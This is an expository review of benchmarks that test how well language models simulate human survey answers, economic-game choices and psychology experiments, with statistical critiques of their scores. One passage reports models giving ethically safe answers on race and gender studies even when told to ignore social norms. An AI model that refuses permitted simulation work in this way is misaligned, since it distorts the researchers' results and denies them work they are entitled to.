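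Larger models may not be better at simulating every kind of behavior. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) used a battery of 30 tests on how people protect their data and accounts. OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 and its larger ones 56.5, on that battery's own scale. People often make careless decisions about security, and a more capable model may be worse at reproducing them. Longer reasoning didn't help on these tests either.

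Hu and colleagues also compared SimBench scores with scores on capability benchmarks. The correlation was strongest, at r = 0.94, for MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and weakest, at 0.48, for a set of competition mathematics problems. They conclude that simulating people draws on broad knowledge and reasoning. But they compared only eight models, from a small Llama to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and almost any two abilities that improve with size will correlate across such a range. The small sample also makes the correlations imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 0.94 runs from about 0.7 to 0.99, and the interval for the mathematics problems overlaps it. MMLU-Pro might help a researcher rule out weak models, but a model's exam score doesn't show which human behaviors the model predicts badly.

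### One model, twenty different scores

The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on each dataset in SimBenchPop.

| Dataset | What people answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | Is this chatbot reply unsafe? | 78.0 |
| Moral Machine Classic | Three versions of the trolley problem | 70.7 |
| OpinionQA | US opinion surveys | 67.2 |
| Wisdom of Crowds | Factual questions and word analogies | 56.8 |
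| General knowledge test | Yes/no knowledge questions | 53.0 |
| Big Five | Personality questionnaire | 51.2 |
| Afrobarometer | African opinion survey | 47.8 |
| ChaosNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 45.8 |
| European Social Survey | European opinion survey | 44.5 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | International opinion surveys | 44.1 |
| ISSP | International social surveys | 42.2 |
| TISP | Trust in science | 33.2 |
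| ConspiracyCorr | Belief in conspiracy theories | 30.1 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | Personality questionnaire | 27.0 |
| Latinobarómetro | Latin American opinion survey | 19.6 |
| Number Game | Which number fits a pattern? | 19.4 |
| Choices13k | Choices between gambles | 5.5 |
| Machiavellianism | Personality questionnaire | −9.2 |
| Jester | How funny is this joke? | −19.2 |
| Moral Machine | Whom should a self-driving car spare? | −38.2 |

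The standard deviation of these scores is about 30 points. The model would seem an excellent simulator if tested only on judgments of chatbot safety, but useless if tested only on self-driving cars.

Even closely related tasks can give opposite results. Moral Machine and Moral Machine Classic come from the same website and both ask who should die in an accident, but the model scored 109 points higher on Moral Machine Classic. In the classic version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philosophers have debated this dilemma for decades, and the model probably encountered many discussions of it in training. Moral Machine, the larger dataset, contains automatically varied accidents, such as a choice between a woman with two children on a crossing and a woman with two elderly passengers in the car. Moral Machine Classic has only 15 test cases, but that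 alone can't explain such a large gap.

Hu and colleagues see a pattern in the scores, with models predicting stated opinions better than choices. Models do mostly score higher on opinion surveys than on choices about gambles and accidents, but the pattern is a poor guide to any particular survey. Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro ask similar questions about democracy and the economy, yet the model scores 47.8 on one and 19.6 on the other, and GPT-4.1 scores 48.7 and 2.2.

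The SimBench paper also suggests that safety training prevents models from expressing unpleasant traits and beliefs, and it lists Machiavellianism, conspiracy theories and jokes as areas of severe failure. The five best models all score below zero on Machiavellianism and jokes. But they score between 16 and 33 on conspiracy theories, which is mediocre though well above the uniform guess. GPT-4.1 scores 61.9 on right-wing authoritarianism, so safety training evidently doesn't block every such attitude.

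Some of the spread comes from how the score works. A model scores below zero when it does worse than the uniform guess, which can happen with fairly small errors if people split almost evenly. Hu and colleagues' regression on the raw distances suggests that this happened with Moral Machine. At the same level of human disagreement, the models' predictions were about 0.04 closer to the human answers there than on Afrobarometer. The model's −38.2 doesn't show unusually large errors, but it is still a failure, because the model predicted clear majorities that didn't exist or missed those that did.

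### Instruction tuning and disagreement

Instruction tuning improves a model's predictions when people mostly agree on an answer but worsens them when people strongly disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured human disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if answers are spread evenly across the options. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of around 0.8, equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Above that level, the base models did better.

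The correlation between human disagreement and the benefit of tuning was r = −0.942. This figure describes averages over groups of questions with similar entropy. Averaging removes most of the variation between questions, so the correlation is a poor guide to how tuning affects any single question.

The proposed explanation concerns what each stage of training optimises. In the first stage, the model's distribution *q* moves towards the distribution of human text *p*, by minimising

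KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

This quantity becomes very large if *q* is close to zero for something people write, so the model learns to give some probability to everything people write. Later training with rewards minimises KL(q‖σ) = Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is a target distribution that favours highly rated answers. An answer with almost no probability under *q* contributes almost nothing to this sum, so the model can drop it with little penalty. The direction of the formula can't be the whole explanation, because both quantities are zero when the model matches its target exactly. The extra weight that the target gives to highly rated answers also matters.

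Even rewards designed for simulation can have this effect. Suppose 70% of people answer yes, and training rewards a model each time its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. The model matches 70% of the time if it always answers yes, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time if it answers yes as often as the population does. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, instead rewarded a model for giving each answer as often as people in the same demographic group did. Compared with rewards for exact matches, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence on OpinionQA by 34.5% on the kinds of questions used in training and by 14.6% on held-out questions, without making individual answers less accurate.

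Instruction tuning improves SimBench scores overall, although it makes predictions less varied. In a statistical decomposition, Hu and colleagues attribute a gain of 6.46 points to benefits such as following the prompt better and a loss of 1.74 points to the reduced variety, for a net gain of 4.72. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, keeps more of the variety but scores only 8.54, about half the score of the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size.

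This comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of asking differently, because the tuned models stated percentages while the researchers read the base models' predictions from token probabilities. When Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the tuned models as well, every one of them did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The trade-off is still plausible, and *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes the narrow spread of newer models' answers to the same kind of training. But the figure of 4.72 points depends on the method of asking, and a researcher who draws single answers from a tuned model may see more of the harm than of the benefit.

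### Predicting specific groups

Models predict the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of the general population. Hu and colleagues took the five best models and compared their scores for a demographic group with their scores for everyone on the same question. All five did worse on groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The loss depended on the characteristic that defined the group:

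| Characteristic | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity and religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. But a small loss doesn't prove that a model accounts for how a group differs from others. Men and women give similar answers to most survey questions, so a model that ignored gender would lose little by predicting the general population's answer for both. Ma and colleagues make the same point about training, where a model can match a population well while ignoring demographic information.

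### What the battery leaves out, and what newer models reach

Each SimBench question stands alone, so there are no negotiations, repeated games or conversations in which one answer affects the next. Hu and colleagues presented every question in English, including those that people originally answered in other languages, so that a model's language skills wouldn't affect its score. SimBench therefore doesn't test how well a model simulates, for example, Peruvians answering in Spanish. It also defines each group by only one characteristic. It includes women and people over 65 but not women over 65, because combined groups were too small to give reliable percentages. Silicon samples usually combine many characteristics in each persona, and SimBench provides no evidence about how well that works.

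Leakage is also possible, since much of the data is public. Hu and colleagues consider it unlikely to have had much effect, because most of the data is in specialised file formats and a model that had memorised OpinionQA would score close to 100 on it. The second argument rules out complete memorisation but not partial leakage. Pollsters also publish their main results as ordinary text, which a model can learn without reading the data files.

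Hu and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2025, and the models they tested date from the first half of that year or earlier. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen newer models on 961 older survey questions, 940 of them from six of SimBench's survey datasets. They used a different score, which expresses a model's accuracy as a number of human respondents. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of *r* randomly chosen people:

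r = V / G,

where *G* is the model's average squared error and *V* is the average squared error of a poll of one person. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was worth 21. Five smaller models with public weights were worth 6 to 8. A uniform guess was worth 4.4.

These numbers allow a rough comparison with SimBench. Claude Fable 5.2's squared error was about a fifth of the uniform guess's, so its typical error was a little under half as large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average SimBench score of 44 on the same six surveys, which means its error was about 56% of the uniform guess's. The two measures treat large errors differently, but the comparison suggests that models have made moderate progress on surveys. Bang and colleagues didn't test the gambles, jokes and moral dilemmas on which the 2025 models did worst.

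Their results also bear on two of SimBench's weak points, possible leakage and its way of asking. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, far more than on any other survey, and Bang and colleagues suspect memorisation. But on 250 questions that pollsters asked after the models were trained, the models ranked in almost the same order and the best was worth 49 respondents, so leakage can't explain most of their accuracy. How the models were asked also mattered less than *When Synthetic Users Fail* would suggest. When Claude Fable 5.2 answered as sixteen individual personas, the average of its answers was worth 22 respondents, almost as many as the percentages it stated. For GPT-6.1 Sol, another strong model, using personas reduced the figure from 20 to 16.

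Claude Fable 5.2 predicted demographic groups' answers to recent US polls as accurately as a survey of 27 people from the group would. For broad groups such as men and women, the best model matched a survey of 34 people, while using the whole population's real answer as the prediction matched a survey of 179. The models improved greatly when the prompt included that real answer. Across all twenty groups, Claude Fable 5.2 rose from the equivalent of 27 respondents to 163, because it no longer had to estimate the general level of opinion, only how the group differed from it.

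Newer models are also uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on OpinionQA but only 17 on Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, and 13 on GlobalOpinionQA. Half of its squared error across all the older questions came from the tenth it predicted worst.

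## Testing individuals and populations separately with BehaviorBench

SimBench scores the percentages a model predicts for a whole group, which is little help to a researcher who wants to predict a particular person's answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores models separately on individuals and on populations. It first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision covers 20 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which both came out in July. The models that predict individuals best are often not the ones that best reproduce a population.

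### Twelve tasks from one formula

Huang and colleagues write human behavior as a conditional probability,

p(y | x, c; K),

where *y* is what a person does, *x* is the person's characteristics, *c* is the situation and *K* is knowledge about behavior. Most batteries test only whether a model can predict *y*. BehaviorBench has 12 tasks in four groups:

- predicting or simulating *y* (six tasks)
- choosing *y* to reach a goal (one task)
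- inferring *x*, such as a person's age or personality (three tasks)
- applying *K* to research and economics problems (two tasks)

The game data come from MobLab, an online platform on which 76,035 people played economic games between 2015 and 2023. The personality data come from 19,630 people who answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The questionnaire respondents come from 158 countries, but their median age is 22. Both datasets are public, so language models may have seen them in training.

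For the research task, Huang and colleagues used 2025 articles from the *American Economic Review* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. GPT-5 divided each title and abstract into parts such as context, method and outcome. The tested model predicts one part from the earlier ones. The other knowledge task consists of 124 multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad.

Three of the 12 tasks don't measure fidelity. The olympiad questions have correct answers, and the research task rewards a model for guessing what a paper contains. In the goal-directed task, the model plays a beauty contest against recorded human choices. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The best models won 17% of their sessions, which would be an average result in a group of six. A researcher looking for a good simulator can ignore these three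 tasks, but they count towards the individual ranking.

### A dictator game and a hidden answer

In one game task, the prompt describes a dictator game and gives the model $100 to divide with another player. The prompt includes no persona, so any variety in the answers comes from random sampling. Huang and colleagues run the task many times and compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of MobLab players' choices. This task has no individual score because the model isn't simulating a particular person.

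In one survey task, the model receives a person's answers to nine questions about a trait such as extraversion, each on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and predicts that person's answer to a tenth. (The paper says the model receives all 49 other answers, but the prompt template contains only these nine.) The individual score is the percentage of answers the model predicts exactly. For the population score, Huang and colleagues pool the same predictions for each question and compare their distribution with that of the real answers.

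### Wasserstein distance

SimBench's total variation distance treats a prediction of $49 as completely wrong if the person gave $50. BehaviorBench instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are. For two sets of the same size, sort each from lowest to highest, pair them off in order and average the gaps. The general formula is

W(P, Q) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

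where F(t) and G(t) are the shares of answers in P and Q that are no greater than *t*.

Suppose four people in a dictator game give $0, $20, $50 and $50. The numbers are invented.

| Simulated gifts | Average (people: $30) | Gaps | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | $50 | 50, 30, 0, 0 | 20 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | $30 | 30, 10, 20, 20 | 20 |
| 10, 30, 60, 60 | $40 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |

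A simulation that always gives $30 matches the human average exactly, but it scores worse than one that gives $10 too much on average and has the right spread.

If a model gives the same answer every time, its distance is how far the average person is from that answer. In the real dictator game, 11 of the 20 models have a distance of exactly 25.8. They come from several companies, so almost certainly each gave the same answer on every run, presumably $50. In another game, players choose how many of 100 boxes to open, earning a point for each but losing everything if they open the one with a bomb. Twelve models tie at a distance of 17.7, probably because they always opened 50 boxes, the number with the highest expected winnings.

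The models vary their answers more when given information about the player. In another task, they receive a person's choices in other games before predicting that person's gift in the dictator game. Adding these choices reduced the distance from 25.8 to 5.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 8.1 for Claude Opus 5. Huang and colleagues used fixed prompts throughout, and they regard the scores as a lower limit on how well a model can perform, since a researcher could adapt the prompt to her task.

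### How close the best models come

Unlike SimBench, BehaviorBench allows for chance variation in the human sample. Huang and colleagues resample the human answers to estimate the lowest distance a model could be expected to reach. They draw as many answers as there are in the data, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They measure the distance between this new sample and the original, repeat the procedure 1,000 times and average the distances.

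The table gives the best result among the 20 models on each of the nine tasks with a population score. Game choices are on a scale from 0 to 100, survey answers from 1 to 5, and personality scores from 10 to 50.

| What the model predicts | Best individual score | Best distance | Human lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | – | 16.3 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Next move, from earlier rounds | off by 17.7 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
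| First move, from other games | off by 24.8 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| Survey answer, from demographics | 32.4% correct | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| Next survey answer, from previous ones | 43.1% correct | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Hidden survey answer, from related ones | 49.0% correct | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Personality score, from demographics | off by 6.3 | 3.23 | 0.65 | 5.0 |
| Personality score, from the other four | off by 6.0 | 3.60 | 0.65 | 5.5 |
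| Age, from personality | off by 9.1 years | 1.67 | 0.42 | 4.0 |

On average, the best distance is 4.6 times the lower bound. No single model matches this average, because the best results come from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leads the population ranking, averages about 5.6 times the lower bound.

The low ratios on survey answers are less impressive than they look, because each of these tasks has 1,000 predictions spread over 50 questions, or about 20 people per question. Such small samples raise the lower bound. More human data would reduce that bound and might reveal larger errors.

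A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and always choosing each question's most popular answer would do better, so some of the 32.4% individual accuracy does not come from the model's use of demographics. Knowing a person's related answers helps the model much more than knowing their age, gender and country, which is an argument for digital twins over short personas.

### What a ranking conceals

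Huang and colleagues use the mean win rate to combine results measured in dollars, percentages and years into one ranking. A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over tasks.

The mean win rate discards the size of every difference between models. On the hidden-answer task, Claude Opus 5 was right 49.0% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, 48.0%. These gaps could easily be chance, but each counts as much as a 20-point gap between neighbouring models would. The mean win rate also can't show whether any model is good enough to use. For the best model at simulating first moves in games, the distance from the human answers is still eight times the lower bound.

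A model's position also depends on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on games and B beats A on surveys, so they tie at 50%. A third model is then added, and it comes last on games but between the two on surveys. A stays at 50% while B rises to 75%, although neither model's answers have changed. Four of BehaviorBench's 20 entrants are versions of one model, Socrates, which researchers trained on social-science survey data, so whatever the four have in common has extra influence on the ranking.

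### Why individual and population rankings diverge

Only Claude Opus 5 (first on individuals, third on populations) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (second on individuals, first on populations) rank in the top three on both. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from third on individuals to ninth on populations, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls from fourth to eleventh. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, ranks second on populations but 18th on individuals. It would still rank 18th on individuals without the three tasks that don't measure fidelity.

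Huang and colleagues compared the spread of simulated and human answers for the seven models that made the top five in either ranking. The six general-purpose models reproduced between 0.53 (Claude Opus 5) and 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the human standard deviation, while Centaur reproduced 0.93. However, Centaur's average answers missed the human average by 0.38 standard deviations, more than those of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5 (0.26) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.31).

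A good forecaster's predictions should be somewhat under-dispersed. Suppose the information a model has about people explains 28% of the variance in their answers. The best guess for each person is the average answer of similar people, and the standard deviation of these averages is only √0.28, or about 0.53, of the population's. A model can restore the missing spread by drawing at random from the answers that similar people give, but this doubles its average squared error because the random variation in its own answer is added to the person's. With limited information about each person, one set of answers can't both minimize error for individuals and match the population's spread.

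A researcher can get around this by asking for individual answers and the population's distribution separately. Huang and colleagues also had models state the distribution of a population's answers, as in SimBench. For most general-purpose models, the stated distribution was closer to the human one than the distribution of their individual answers was. For first moves in games, Claude Opus 5's distance from the human distribution fell from 26.7 to 8.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 21.3 to 5.4. Centaur's rose from 16.9 to 32.3, and it ranked last of the 17 models in this comparison.

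Stating a distribution doesn't always help. On the hidden-answer task, Claude Opus 5's stated distributions had a distance of 0.39, compared with 0.34 for its individual predictions. The model has enough information about each person on this task for its predictions to differ between people without added randomness. A researcher who needs one row of data per participant, for example to run a regression, also can't use stated percentages.

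### How under-dispersion distorts effects and significance tests

Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If a simulation gets the difference right but its answers have too small a standard deviation, the standardised effect is too large. When the simulated standard deviation is 0.70 of the human one, the effect is 1.4 times its correct size, and at 0.53 it is 1.9 times its correct size. In the invented example below, people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the simulated answers have 0.53 of that.

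| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between conditions | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard deviation | 25 | 13.25 |
| Standardised effect | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| *p*-value with 100 participants per condition | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Participants per condition needed for 80% power | 392 | 110 |

The simulated difference is clearly significant, but the same difference among 200 real people is not. If the researcher uses the simulation as a pilot and recruits 110 people per condition, her human study's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect, will be about 32% instead of 80%. She will probably miss the effect and may wrongly conclude that it isn't real. The distortion would disappear only if the simulated difference shrank in proportion to the standard deviation.

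*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites a case of this from a study by Bisbee and colleagues, in which a standard power formula applied to simulated answers implied that a fraction of the usual human sample would be enough. Because a model's answers are also not independent of one another, the 2025 paper recommends treating answers from the same model run as a cluster and estimating their variance from a pilot with that model.

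### Training on the same games and questions

Huang and colleagues tested whether training could improve both kinds of score at once. They fine-tuned two models with public weights, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, by training them further on 649,394 examples covering 11 of the 12 tasks, all except the olympiad questions. Population scores improved by 46% to 63% and individual scores by 4.0% to 12.3%.

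No person appears in both the training and test data, so the models can't have memorised the test participants. But nearly all the games and survey questions appear in both. For predicting survey answers from demographics alone, the training set has 88,300 examples across 50 questions, or about 1,800 answers to each question in the test. A model that learned only how often people choose each option would improve greatly on the population score and slightly on the individual score, which is roughly the pattern Huang and colleagues found.

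The experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can predict how new people from the same population will answer questions it was trained on. This would be useful to a company that asks the same questions every month. A researcher with a new question needs a model that also works on questions it wasn't trained on, and the experiment tests this much less. Huang and colleagues kept one game out of training, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. For the research task, they trained on articles from before 2025 and tested only on articles from 2025. A stronger test would keep whole questionnaires and types of game out of training.

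Fine-tuning also lowered the smaller model's score on the olympiad questions from 73.9% to 53.3%. Most of the drop came from questions that the original model had answered by writing out its reasoning, where accuracy fell from 81.0% to 27.8%. In one example, the original model worked through a wage calculation step by step, while the tuned model immediately gave a wrong answer. The drop doesn't matter for simulating survey answers, but a researcher who also wants help with analysis should use a different model for that.

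### What other batteries cover

Huang and colleagues compare BehaviorBench with seven other batteries, none of which scores both individuals and populations. Like SimBench, SubPOP tests how well models predict the distribution of a population's answers. Its questions come from opinion polls. GLEE, GTBench and GAMA-Bench measure how well models play strategic games, mostly against other models.

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict individuals' survey answers. It uses International Social Survey Programme data from more than 480,000 respondents in over 30 countries. Models predicted individuals' answers with 30–40% accuracy, which varied by topic and demographic group. SocioBench covers many more subjects than BehaviorBench's single personality questionnaire, so it is the more relevant test for someone planning a survey on a subject such as religion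 or work.

*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SOUL-Index, which tests a wider range of behavior than the other batteries. Its 23 tasks cover conversation, social skills, reasoning about other people's minds, role-play and judgment. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model for it, OSim-8B, partly on the tasks' own training data. OSim-8B came first or joint first on 8 of the 23 tasks, more than any leading commercial model, but it came first on none of BehaviorBench's 12 tasks.

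Zhou and colleagues also trained separate copies of a small model on each of the five kinds of data. Each copy was best at predicting human text of the kind it had trained on. On the other kinds, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times as high as on its own kind. Even when developers train a model to simulate human behavior, skill at simulating one kind evidently doesn't transfer fully to another.

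BehaviorBench doesn't test whether a model correctly estimates the effects of an experiment, and the comparison has no column for this. A model that gives realistic answers may still get these effects wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behavior. The models' errors on individual answers were 7% larger than those of two standard regression methods, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

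Li and Ji selected the prompts that best reproduced individual answers, using only participants who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental data would have to do. Selecting prompts this way increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome.

Each of BehaviorBench's population scores also covers a single question or game, so the scores don't measure whether answers to different questions are related the way people's are. In the climate experiment, belief in climate change was weakly correlated with taking action among human participants (r = 0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and up to 0.75 with other prompts. A simulation could match the distributions of belief and action perfectly and still greatly exaggerate how often believers act.

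## Re-running published experiments with simulated participants

Unlike SimBench and BehaviorBench, two other batteries test whether a model reproduces the difference between the conditions of an experiment. Their developers gave language models the materials from whole published experiments and repeated the original statistical analysis on the answers. One battery covers 156 experiments and counts how many results match the originals. The other has only 12 studies but compares 40 combinations of model and persona design.

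### 156 experiments from psychology and management

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou published the larger set of re-run experiments in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025. They chose experiments in which people read about an invented situation and say how they would react. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Ning Li explains that human participants don't need to have lived through such situations to respond to them, so a language model might be able to respond too.

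According to Hullman and colleagues, the experiments were selected at random from those published in five leading journals over the past decade. The team ran them on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, testing nearly 700 main effects and more than 160 interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, such as whether a manager apologises. In an interaction, the size of that difference depends on another factor, such as whether the manager is new.

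A main effect counted as replicated if the simulated effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human one. The three models replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, according to the abstract of Cui and colleagues' paper.

The models sometimes struggled with concepts that people take for granted, or gave the same answer on every run, so the team supplemented the original materials with explanations and with instructions meant to simulate a varied population. Ning Li compares this to highlighting key information for human participants who skim. But the researchers could check each run against a published result. Someone testing a new hypothesis has no such result to help her work out which explanations the model needs, so her simulation may well do worse than these rates suggest.

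Replication rates were lower for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Hullman and colleagues cite a drop from 77% to 42%. Ning Li attributes this to the models' tendency to choose ethically safe answers, even when told to ignore social norms. If human participants rate a job applicant lower because of her ethnicity, and the model rates all applicants alike, the simulation will show no discrimination. A researcher who studies prejudice should therefore expect a replication rate closer to 42% than to 81%.

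### Significant effects where people showed none

All three models produced larger effects than the original experiments. When the original experiment found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

Ning Li suggests that human data are noisy because people's minds wander, whereas repeated calls to a model all reach essentially the same participant. That would make the answers within each condition too similar, which inflates standardised effects, as with BehaviorBench. Differences in wording between two versions of a scenario will also probably shift a model's average answer slightly for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. If nearly all the answers within each condition are identical, even a tiny shift passes a significance test.

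Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found some effect sizes far larger than any in the human experiments they simulated. They re-ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a replication project, and collected 1,000 simulated answers for each setup. At low temperatures, 12 effect sizes were above 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect was above 2.0 in either Many Labs 2 or the original studies. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but often unusable. At the highest setting, two of the models gave enough valid answers for only 5 of the 14 studies.

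### Why a high replication rate cannot support discovery

Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management (Tsinghua SEM, 2025) illustrates the replication rate by saying that if a human experiment found that rewards increase motivation, a model had over a 70% chance of reaching the same conclusion. A researcher looking for new effects needs the reverse probability, which is the chance that rewards increase motivation given that the model found this effect.

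Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, of which 30 are true, and simulates an experiment to test each one. The table uses the highest replication rate, 81%, with the lowest and highest rates at which simulations gave significant results when the human experiments had not. For comparison, it includes human experiments with 80% power and the usual 5% false positive rate.

| | True hypotheses found | False positives | Share of significant results that are true |
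|---|---|---|---|
| Human experiments | 24.0 | 3.5 | 87% |
| Simulation, 68% false positives | 24.3 | 47.6 | 34% |
| Simulation, 83% false positives | 24.3 | 58.1 | 29% |

She knew before the simulation that 30% of her hypotheses were true. Among those "confirmed" in the simulation, 29% to 34% are true, so she has learned almost nothing. In the last row, the hypotheses that failed are true slightly more often (32%) than the "confirmed" ones.

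The general rule is

odds after a significant result = odds before × (replication rate / false-positive rate).

With a replication rate of 81% and a false-positive rate of 83%, the last factor is 0.98. A higher replication rate can't make up for so many false positives, because a model that found the predicted effect in every experiment would replicate all the real effects but couldn't distinguish them from the false ones. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 35% for even half of the significant results to be true, and to 9% for 80% of them to be true.

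Some of the human nulls may be real effects that the original experiments were too small to detect, so some of the models' false positives may be correct. But even if half of the human nulls were real effects, and the models detected real effects 81% of the time, they would still have to find effects in 55% to 85% of the genuine nulls to reach the observed rates of 68% to 83%. At 55%, only 39% of the significant results in the example would reflect real effects.

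Cui and colleagues' models are old, and newer ones may produce fewer false positives. A researcher could also ignore statistical significance and start with the hypotheses for which the model predicts the largest effects. That would help if larger simulated effects were more likely to be real, but a replication rate doesn't measure this.

Ning Li proposes running trial experiments with AI before involving people. A simulation can still help find confusing instructions, but the rates above don't justify dropping or funding a hypothesis based on whether its simulation succeeded.

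### HumanStudy-Bench

The smaller battery is Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*. It turns published articles into experiments that any simulated participant can take, in three stages followed by scoring:

- **Filter.** A language model checks whether an article describes its materials and statistical tests fully enough to repeat, and rules out studies that need equipment such as a brain scanner.
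- **Extract.** A language model converts the article into structured data, including the participants' characteristics, the conditions, the order of the tasks and the human results.
- **Execute.** The software takes each simulated participant through the tasks in order and records the answers.

The software then repeats the original statistical tests on the simulated answers. Human reviewers check what the language models extract and decide which studies to include.

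The 12 studies cover individual judgment, strategic games and social psychology. In one, people estimate a quantity after seeing an arbitrary high or low number. In another, they form an impression of someone from a list of traits. The original studies date from 1946 to 2003, and most of their participants were Western university students. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of these studies.

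A later version of the benchmark also checks the human result for each hypothesis against later, independent human experiments or meta-analyses. It scores only the 45 hypotheses whose direction this evidence supported, and leaves out those with mixed, contrary or missing evidence. For 21 of the 45, the later studies had tested the same comparison or a very similar one, while for the other 24 they supported only the broader effect.

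The benchmark copies the sample sizes of the original studies, which gives 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and persona design. This is sensible because simulated participants cost very little, and a researcher who generated 100,000 of them could make almost any difference statistically significant.

### How HumanStudy-Bench scores agreement

The Probability Alignment Score measures whether the simulation and the human study support the same conclusion. Simply checking whether both are significant would treat *p*-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposites. The score instead starts from a Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the effect exists is

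π = Λ / (1 + Λ).

With π(h) for the human data and π(a) for the simulated data, the score is the probability that both have an effect or both have none:

S = π(h) π(a) + (1 − π(h)) (1 − π(a)).

If the human data give a probability of 0.95 and the simulated data give 0.80, the score is (0.95 × 0.80) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.77. If the human evidence is evenly balanced, at 0.50, every simulation scores 0.50, so an uninformative study doesn't favor any model over another. For hypotheses that predict a direction, the benchmark also distinguishes positive from negative effects.

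Even a perfect simulation would not score 1, because some of the human studies are small. The developers estimated this ceiling by generating artificial replications with the original sample sizes, treating each published result as true. The replications scored 0.848 on average.

A second measure, the Effect Consistency Score, compares effect sizes. It is the correlation between simulated and human effects, multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets differ in average or spread. The ceiling for this score is 0.972.

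### What the simulated participants got wrong

In the later version, the best of the 40 combinations had an alignment score of 0.589, and the average was 0.46. On individual tests, 25% of scores were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1. Where people showed a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, excluding human effects close to zero.

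Three of the studies illustrate the different kinds of error:

- In a framing experiment, people's preference between a certain and a risky option reverses when the outcomes are worded as losses instead of gains. Most combinations chose the certain option under both wordings, so the effect disappeared.
- In a study of intention, a company chairman knowingly causes a side effect. When it was harmful, 82% of people called it intentional, and when it was helpful, 23% did. The typical simulation gave 95.7% and 0%, a gap of about 96 points instead of 59.
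- In a study of campus drinking, students thought other students were more comfortable with it than they were themselves. The gap was 1.71 points among people and typically 0.63 in the simulations.

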